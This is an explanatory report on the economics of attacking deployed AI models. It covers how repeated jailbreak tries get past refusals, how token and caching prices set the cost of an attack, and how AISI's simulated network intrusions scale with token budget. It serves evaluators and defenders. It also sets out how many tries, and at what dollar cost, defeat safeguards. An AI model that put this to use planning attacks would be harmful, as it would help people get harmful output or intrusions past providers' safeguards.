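# The economics of attackers' inference spending on deployed AI models

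## What an attacker buys with inference spending

Inference is running a trained AI model to get output. It takes computing time, and providers generally charge for it by the token, a unit of text the model reads or writes that is often a short word or part of a longer one. An attacker here is a person or group that wants something harmful from a released model and can pay for more than one try. The economics of attackers' inference spending covers how much an attack costs, how that cost changes as prices fall, who can afford it, and how much defenders can add to it.

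Attackers' inference spending matters more now because a model's performance depends more and more on how much its user spends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinements after the main training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more training.

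Someone who phones a busy doctor's surgery faces the same situation on a small scale. Suppose each call has the same independent one-in-twenty chance of getting through. A person who rang once would probably report that the line does not work, but a person who rang fifty times would have about a 92% chance of reaching the receptionist at least once. The caller could also join the queue and stay on hold for an hour. The caller knows at once when somebody picks up, but an attacker often cannot tell immediately that an attempt has worked. The verifier is whatever the attacker uses to find out (a test, a running program, an expert), and it can cost more than the tokens.

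### A refused response or a difficult piece of work

Inference spending can buy a response that a model's safeguards would normally prevent. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and many add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. But a model's output varies between tries, so an attacker who pays for many tries may occasionally get an answer to a request that nearly always fails. The attacker needs the extra tries to get past the safeguards, since the model may be able to write the text on the first try.

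An attacker can also buy the completion of a task that the model rarely completes, such as a long intrusion into a practice computer network. The task is so difficult that the model may accept it every time and still fail nineteen times in twenty.

Attempts to get past a refusal are usually short and cheap, but the attacker may need many of them, and the eventual answer may be wrong, so somebody competent has to check it. Attempts at difficult work can take millions of tokens each, though success is often easy to recognise because the program runs or the login works. Some harmful projects face both obstacles. If the safeguards let through one request in ten and the model then completes the work one time in twenty, only one attempt in 200 succeeds (again assuming independence). About 180 of those 200 attempts end early in a refusal, so the attacker pays the full cost of only about 20.

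Two attackers with similar success rates on a single try can need very different numbers of tries to reach the same target, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). The paper therefore proposes reporting the number of tries needed to succeed on a stated share of harmful requests.

### Many attempts or one long run

An attacker can spend the same number of tokens on a thousand short attempts, one very long run, or something in between, such as twenty runs of moderate length. An attempt is one independent try at a task, which can be as small as a single question. A run is one continuous session in which a model works on a task. The model often works as an AI agent, meaning that it is connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, with software that lets it act over many steps.

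Separate attempts each start from scratch, which is wasteful when the work consists of gathering information. But the attacker can run many at once, and an early mistake ruins only one of them. In a long run, the model can build on what it has found and correct its mistakes, though an early mistake that it doesn't correct can waste the rest of the budget.

Which method gives more for the money depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call the two methods "parallel" and "serial" scaling. Working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), they found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its state from step to step. This is likely because each new attempt in such an environment has to rebuild what the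 last one had set up.

Longer runs do not always produce better results. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair problems. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. These were ordinary repairs, so the pattern may not hold for an attacker's tasks.

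### How providers count and charge for tokens

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. As Bai and colleagues explain, output is the most expensive because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Fresh input, which the model processes for the first time, costs less. Cached input costs the least. With prompt caching, the provider stores the result of processing a stretch of text and reuses it when a later request starts with the same text.

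Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, prices output at five times the rate for fresh input on every listed model. Writing text to the cache costs 25% more than fresh input if the cache lasts five minutes, and twice as much as fresh input if it lasts an hour. Reading the text back costs a tenth of the fresh input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's price list also has separate columns for input, cached input, cache writes and output.

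Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate working that comes before the visible answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. The user pays for these tokens as output but does not see them, so the length of a reply is a bad measure of what it cost. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. If the user has set a low limit on output, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the user then pays for the reasoning but receives no visible answer.

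### Why an agent's bill consists largely of rereading

A model retains nothing from the previous step of a run, so the software around it sends the history back at every step for the model to process again. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that output tokens become input tokens on the next turn, and that the input total can become enormous.

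A hypothetical run shows how quickly input grows. The run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and lasts 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the last. In total, it reads 2.95 million tokens and writes 25,000, a ratio of 118 to 1. The table shows the cost of this run at Anthropic's usual price ratios, with the price of fresh input as the unit and a five-minute cache that never lapses.

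| Category | Tokens | Price per token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, written to the cache | 108,000 | 1.25 | 135,000 |
| Old text, reread from the cache | 2,842,000 | 0.1 | 284,200 |
| Output | 25,000 | 5 | 125,000 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | 544,200 |

Without caching, the same run would cost 3,075,000 units, more than five times as much. The blended price, which is the total cost divided by the total tokens, is about 0.18 of the price of fresh input here, so multiplying the token count by the ordinary input price would overstate the bill by a factor of about 5.5. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the input to 10.9 million tokens, nearly four times as much, because the model rereads everything before it at each added step. Developers limit this growth through compaction, in which the model replaces old history with a summary.

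In two studies of agent runs, most of the input was text the agent had already read. *TokenCast* (2026) traces an agent that answered a question about a long document on its first call but failed to save the answer because a file of that name already existed. The agent needed five more calls to fix this, and each reread roughly 130,000 tokens and wrote no more than 350. Input made up 99.7% of the total tokens. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software bugs, cache reads accounted for 96% of input volume. Failed repairs in that study used 32.5% more input tokens than successful ones with the agent Codex, and 440.4% more with Gemini CLI.

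Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem and 1,200 times as many as a coding chat. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in dollars as well as in tokens, despite the discount. That may not hold for models with steeper discounts. In the made-up run above, pricing cache reads at a fortieth of the uncached input price would cut rereading from about half the bill to about a fifth. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists cache reads in a separate column because they dominate the raw token count but don't represent comparable computing. A total such as "100 million tokens" is therefore a poor guide to an attack's cost unless the reader also knows how many tokens of each type it includes.

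### What changes once a model is released

Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls or licenses. The provider sees their requests and can slow a customer down, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and can no longer see who uses the open model or for what. An attacker who runs an open model still has to pay for computing instead of a provider's tokens, and the largest open models need substantial hardware and skill to run.

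In both cases, the developer decides whether to release the model based on test results obtained with a fixed amount of spending. Evaluators set a token budget, which caps the total input, output and reasoning tokens a run may use. A low score shows what the model did within that budget, but a later user may spend more. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual practice of allowing one submission on a modest budget to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure".

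A test with a small token budget can greatly understate what a model could do with a larger one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The samples were small and the tasks all concerned cybersecurity. On a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from larger budgets. Larger budgets therefore don't always improve results, and a test at a single small budget cannot show whether they would.

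Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares 3 tries per prompt with 100 and finds that estimates of the failure rate stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 tries. That is enough to measure common failures, but a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 tries on average would show no failure in 50 tries about 95% of the time. An attacker who made 5,000 independent tries would almost certainly get past it at least once.

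Evaluators are also at a disadvantage because they must spread their money across many tasks and run each one several times for every new model, while an attacker may need only one success on one target.

### The five questions an estimate must answer

An estimate of the attacker's bill takes five questions in order, because most of the answers feed into the ones that follow.

1. How much effort does success take? The answer is a success curve, the share of tasks solved as a function of attempts made or tokens spent. It has to come with a statement of how the attacker would recognise a success.

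2. What does that effort cost now? The basic figure is cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one attempt in twenty works, a success costs as much as twenty average attempts, failures included. The price per token must be the blended price for that kind of run, and the cost of checking results comes on top.

3. What will it cost later? Prices fall, and newer models may need fewer attempts for the same result. A bill that looks prohibitive on the day of release may not stay so for the period in which the model remains available.

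4. Who can pay? The same sum can deter a lone amateur and mean nothing to a state. McFadyen and colleagues make the related point that both ends of the success curve matter, the high end for what well-resourced actors could do and the low end for misuse by people with little money. Motive counts as well, since a criminal who wants a profit will stop where the bill exceeds the expected takings.

5. What do the defences add? A rate limit (a cap on requests or tokens per unit of time) adds mainly delay, and an account cap adds the cost of more accounts. Monitoring and bans add the cost of regaining access, and the risk of exposure. All of these depend on a provider standing between the attacker and the model, so the answer has to be worked out separately for closed and open-weight models.

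## Estimating how many attempts and tokens success takes

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

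If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3%, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The first success takes 333 attempts on average (1/p), but an attacker who can pay for only 333 will fail 37% of the time. A 50% chance of success takes 231 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 1,533. For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

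The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude when every attempt in a test fails. After N failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 3/N. A hundred failures are compatible with p = 3%, and at that rate an attacker would need only about a hundred attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

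The formula applies to one task with one value of p. Evaluators more often have a success rate averaged over many tasks, and putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half the tasks in a set have p = 0.6% and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.3%, as before. The table compares the share of tasks solved in this set with the share solved in a set where every task has p = 0.3%.

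| Attempts per task | Every task at 0.3% | Half at 0.6%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 26.0% | 22.6% |
| 300 | 59.4% | 41.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 49.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50.0% |

At ten attempts per task, the two sets are indistinguishable, and at 100 the gap is only about three points. At 1,000 attempts, estimating from the average gives nearly twice as many successes as the attacker would get.

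The impossible tasks also raise the average number of attempts per success. In the uniform set, that average is 333, no matter when the attacker gives up on a task. In the mixed set, it is about 450 if the attacker gives up on each task after 200 attempts, and about 1,170 if the attacker gives up after 1,000, because the attacker makes the maximum number of attempts on every impossible task.

For an attacker with a single target, the task is either feasible or not, and each failure makes it less likely to be feasible. Starting from even odds, 500 failures in a row would reduce the chance that the task is feasible to about 5%, though many attackers would stop well before that.

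### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Success rates usually vary across tasks, with some tasks easy, some hard and some nearly impossible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, published in early 2026, describes how to measure that variation with a small number of attempts and use it to calculate the success rate for a larger number.

The researchers made n tries at each of 159 harmful requests and counted the successes. They then fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates behind those counts. The fit allows for the fact that a request with no success in 100 tries may still have a success rate above zero. When N is large, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is one of the two fitted parameters. The version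 that generally worked best takes the share measured at n tries as its starting point:

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

Here S(n) is the share of requests for which at least one of n tries succeeded. A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the share grows slowly. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formula contradicts it.)

To check their predictions, the researchers ran 10,000 tries per request for 12 combinations of attack method, target model and automatic judge. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Their predictions tended to be slightly too low, and the largest error was about six points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed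 success rate straight into the repeated-attempt formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions are too low because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. Using the average rate across all requests instead makes the predictions too high.

The single-try success rate is a poor guide to success over many tries, as two of the attack methods show when tested against the same model with the same judge. According to the fitted distributions, the first method succeeded on about 27% of single tries and the second on about 15%. The second had overtaken the first by 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. Putting the first method's 27% into the repeated-attempt formula would have given a predicted success rate of more than 99% after only 20 tries.

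### What Budget@τ measures

Budget@τ is the number of tries per request needed to succeed on a target share τ of the requests. Rearranging the formula gives:

Budget@τ = n × [(1 − S(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Reaching a 95% success rate would take the first method about 27 million tries per request and the second about 5,000, even though the first does better on a single try. The 27 million figure should not be taken literally. Because 1/α is an exponent, a small error in α produces a large error in the estimated number of tries, and nobody has tested the model's predictions at anywhere near that many.

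The published checks of Budget@τ test much shorter extrapolations. Based on 200 tries per request, the predicted budgets for a 95% target were 466, 382 and 197 tries, against true values of 484, 320 and 223. The errors range from 4% to 19%, which is good enough for a cost estimate. But the largest predicted budget was less than two and a half times the 200 tries in the data, and the smallest was under 200.

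A second limit is that the basic version does not allow for requests that never succeed. A Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted share always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. The paper also includes an extension that treats a fraction of requests as unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%. Unlike the basic version, the extension would fit the half-and-half example above. The basic version passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, so evaluators who use it should plot the predicted curve against their own data before trusting it at ten times the number of tries.

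### Counting computing instead of queries

Counting attempts ignores that some attack methods use far more computation per query than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. They estimate the operations needed to process a text as twice the number of model parameters times the number of tokens. The total includes the operations used by the target model, any helper model the attacker runs, and the judge that scores the answers.

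The result is a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average compute used per request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded with that much compute. The researchers derive two summary figures from the curve. One is the amount of compute at which the attack first succeeds on a chosen share of requests, such as half. The other, average efficiency, measures the attacker's success per unit of compute over the whole curve.

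All three attack methods in the study reached a 100% success rate within ten queries against the base version of the open model Tulu 3, which had not yet gone through any safety training. Counting queries would rate the methods as equal, but the compute they needed to succeed on half the requests ranged from 9 trillion to 59 trillion operations. Against Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, it ranged from 23 trillion to 400 trillion. Within a single model, the compute needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average over all categories can hide one that needs little compute.

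The study covers models of at most 8 billion parameters and at most ten queries per request, so its results provide little evidence about the largest models or about attackers who make many more queries. It measures compute in operations, which suits attackers who run an open-weight model better than customers of a closed one, who see the price but not the number of operations. For those customers, the equivalent of a risk-compute curve plots risk against money spent.

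### What larger budgets add to a long run

For difficult work, the number of attempts matters less than how far each one can go. In the widest comparison so far, published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, covering ten models on one and five on the other.

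Each model ran every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one condition, the model could submit answers repeatedly but received only confirmation that each had been saved. In the other, the feedback showed whether each answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The software used compaction when a run grew too long for the model to process at once. It also stopped a run if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

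The table shows the average gain, across models and both conditions, when the budget rose from the upper end of what published tests usually allow to this study's cap. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench gains, which are in that benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
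| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting token budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

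On the cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The first of the two benchmarks consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. In its study with Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An attacker therefore needs more tokens for each further gain. If a doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 1 million to 2 million tokens gains five points for one million more tokens, while raising it from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million more for the same gain.

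AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at different caps. It was high at small caps, where few runs succeeded. As the cap increased, the cost fell, then rose again as the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. An estimate made at a single cap can therefore miss the cheapest way to attack. An attacker who knows roughly which cap gives the lowest cost will stop runs there and start new ones.

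Newer models made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three possible reasons: newer models might solve tasks that older ones could not, solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on five of them they succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. They used fewer output tokens on only four. When estimating cost, consistency matters as much as token savings, because an attacker who succeeds in four runs out of five pays for far fewer failed runs per success than one who succeeds in one out of five.

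### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run on the full budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
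| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the question-and-answer benchmarks, splitting the token budget across several runs helps at all but the smallest budgets. On the other three benchmarks, an attacker with less than several million tokens does better to use them all on one run, because a tenth of the budget is too little to make much progress. Splitting also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

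The token limit for each attempt can make a large difference to the estimated bill. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Short runs use at most 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 0.05), while long runs use up to 167 million. These figures favor short runs, but if the 5% means that one task in twenty is easy and the rest need more tokens, repeating short runs will only solve the same easy tasks again. An evaluator can check for this by running each task several times and looking at the results for each task instead of the average.

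### How token needs grow with the length of the task

Evaluators cannot run every task at every budget, so it would help to predict how many tokens a task needs from its description. AISI found one possible predictor, the time the task would take a skilled person. It compared 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. For each task, it took the fewest tokens with which any tested model succeeded. This number rose as a power of human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 62% more.

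In round numbers, AISI also puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, a one-hour task at millions and a one-week task at billions. These figures rise much faster with task length than the fitted exponents imply. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the exponents imply 18 to 60 times as many tokens, while the round numbers imply about a thousand times as many. The exponents are the safer guide, but only for comparing tasks of broadly similar length.

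The relationship describes the cheapest success that AISI observed and leaves out all failures, so it gives only a minimum cost, and that minimum can change. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, which would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt with at most 2.5 million tokens each. By contrast, AISI cites a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens on rebuilding software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

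The most common summary of progress, the time horizon, is also measured in human time. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's July post, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. As of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is beyond the range AISI could test directly.

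The post adds that, among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. The text of AISI's post does not give doubling times in days, though its charts may be the source. A 60% steeper trend would shorten 67 to 91 days to 42 to 57, so the article's figures are plausible but not exact. Neither range is directly comparable with AISI's better-known estimate of 4.7 months, which starts in late 2024, uses the smaller budget and predates both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 60% figure is better for estimating an attacker's effort because it comes from AISI itself and does not depend on the models' exact dates.

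### The Last Ones, a simulated network attack

The second cybersecurity benchmark in the AISI paper is a single long task called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and there are no defenders to notice it or respond. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run.

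No model AISI tested completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens. In results AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. AISI expects that performance on The Last Ones would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

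If the true success rate were 60% for Mythos Preview and 30% for GPT-5.5, an attacker would need four and nine runs respectively for a 95% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, so an attacker could need anywhere from 3 to 44 runs for the same 95% chance. A cost estimate should reflect that whole range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts, so the evaluator could reduce it by paying for more.

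The simulation has no defenders and provides free access, so it is easier than most real networks, though nobody has measured by how much. The results therefore show how many tokens a capable model needs under these easier conditions.

### Why the verifier decides whether spending helps

The calculations so far apply only if the attacker can tell which attempts succeeded. Suppose an attacker collects 1,000 answers to a difficult question, and each has a 0.3% chance of being right. About three will be right. If the attacker can't tell which, picking one at random gives a 0.3% chance of success, the same as a single attempt, so the money spent on the other 999 answers is wasted.

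An imperfect verifier recovers part of the value, and when successes are rare, how much it recovers depends mostly on how often it accepts wrong answers. If it recognises every correct answer but accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it leaves about three right answers and ten wrong ones, so a random pick from those is right about 23% of the time. If it accepts 5% of the wrong ones, the figure drops to about 6%.

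A verifier can also help during a run, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, and on the other three benchmarks feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. These effects may be smaller because a model can often test its own code, which gives it a partial verifier anyway. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions needed, with the models making 90% of their gains within 5 submissions instead of 14.

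AISI thinks extra computing helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. Harmful projects include both kinds of work. An intruder can see at once whether a login has worked, but someone who wants instructions for a laboratory procedure may have to spend days carrying them out to learn whether they are correct. The number of answers worth buying then depends on how many the attacker can check.

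A second model can sometimes act as the verifier. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a model choose the best of several submissions, and on some benchmarks this recovered much of the performance lost from the lack of feedback. This is unlikely to work as well in fields where the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote the answers.

### Where estimates go wrong

The assumption of independence fails most obviously when the target reacts to failed attempts. In The Last Ones, a failed run has no consequences, so ten runs with a 30% chance of success each would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that each failure carries a 50% risk of alerting the target, which then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding falls to 46%, however much money the attacker has left. Attempts can also depend on each other when the target doesn't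 react, because a model that misunderstands a task once tends to misunderstand it again. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. Dependence can also help the attacker, since a person who studies the failures can improve later attempts. An evaluator can test for dependence by checking whether later attempts succeed at a different rate from earlier ones.

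*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers. Extrapolating past that plateau therefore puts a price on results that no amount of spending would achieve. The paper also finds that matching a model trained with ten times as much computing takes roughly 25 times as much computing at the time of use, and more on harder and longer tasks. An attacker with an old, cheap model therefore cannot count on matching a stronger one by running it longer.

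The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has reached a plateau when the test itself stopped it. Time limits, caps on the number of steps and the rule against repeated answers can all flatten a curve, so interpreting a flat curve requires knowing why the runs ended. On The Last Ones, two of the five models in the AISI paper levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, probably because few steps of the attack remained.

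Finally, a test can make success look easier than it would be for a real attacker, by giving the model extra help or scoring its answers too generously. In its cybersecurity runs, AISI told the models when they had succeeded, which is realistic for an intruder but would not be for someone who wants advice on a subject they don't understand. The automatic judges in the study of repeated tries create a similar problem, because they decide whether an answer looks harmful. Under its instructions, one judge accepts code that contains errors, so some of the successes it counted might have been useless to an attacker.

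Even the condition without feedback in the AISI paper was generous, because it counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, although the model did not know which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The lower rate applies to an attacker who has to rely on the model's final answer.

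## Calculating the bill at current prices

### The cost formula

Once an evaluator has estimated how many attempts an attacker needs and how many tokens each one uses, the bill is:

Bill = attempts × (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) + checking + labour + infrastructure

The quantities in brackets are the average number of tokens used per attempt, including failed attempts. In a long agent run, nearly all fresh input is also written to the cache, so the cache-write price applies to it. For the shortest storage period, Anthropic and OpenAI charge 25% more for cache writes than for ordinary input.

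Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.25, the output $0.375 and an hour of hosting $0.08, for a total of $0.705. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total falls to $0.525. Caching saves only a quarter here because output makes up so much of the bill, but it can save more than four fifths in a run of 100 million tokens.

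### From $12,500 to $85 for the same number of tokens

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A day later, Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced runs of the same size on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at roughly $85 each, 147 times less than Breunig's per-attempt figure.

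Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, worked out that Breunig got the first figure, $12,500, by pricing all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million. Input tokens cost $25 per million.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the difference in list prices explains a factor of five. The remaining factor of 29 comes from the mix of tokens. For models at this price level, cache reads cost $0.50 per million tokens and cache writes cost $6.25, according to Anthropic's price list. The table shows what 100 million tokens would cost under four assumptions.

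| Assumption | Cost at Opus 4.5 and 4.6 prices |
|---|---|
| Every token is output | $2,500 |
| Every token is fresh input, not cached | $500 |
| Every token is a cache read | $50 |
| 97 million cache reads, 2 million cache writes, 1 million output | $86 |

The mix in the last row is illustrative. AISI gives only the total, and other mixes would fit it equally well. At list prices, though, 100 million tokens can cost $85 only if at least 92% of them are cache reads and at most about 1.4% are output. The made-up 50-step run used earlier to explain caching has a similar mix and would cost about $91 per 100 million tokens at these prices.

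Breunig's figure is a valid upper bound, because no mix of tokens can cost more than the same number of output tokens, but it is far too high as an estimate. If Mythos Preview's cache prices had the usual ratio to its input price, the illustrative mix would cost $430 on that model. Crosley gets "a few hundred dollars" by multiplying AISI's $85 by five.

Cache prices need the most care because they apply to nearly all the tokens. If the cache expires while a tool is running, the model has to process the whole history again at the cache-write price. In the illustrative run, losing the cache for one reread token in ten would add about $56, bringing the total to $142. An evaluator with a log of real runs should therefore use its counts of each token type instead of assuming a mix.

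At $85 each, 1,000 runs cost $85,000. Breunig's method would have given $12.5 million for Mythos Preview and $2.5 million for Opus. The attacker's return on that $85,000 depends on the success rate. If each run has a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 runs give about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 30%, the attacker should expect a success within the first few runs, for a few hundred dollars.

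### Repricing the run for current models

We can price the same mix on other models using their providers' price lists. The November 2026 prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Claude Mythos 5.1 prices come from Anthropic's rate card, and the GPT-6 Astra prices match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. All prices are per million tokens, and cache-write prices are for the shortest storage period.

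| Model | Cache read | Cache write | Output | Cost of the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $2.50 (assumed) | $31.25 (assumed) | $125 | $430 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $0.50 | $6.25 | $25 | $86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $12.50 | $50 | $172 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $0.25 | $12.50 | $50 | $99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $20 | $49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $10.00 | $40 | $99 |
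| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $10.00 (assumed) | $40 | $79 |

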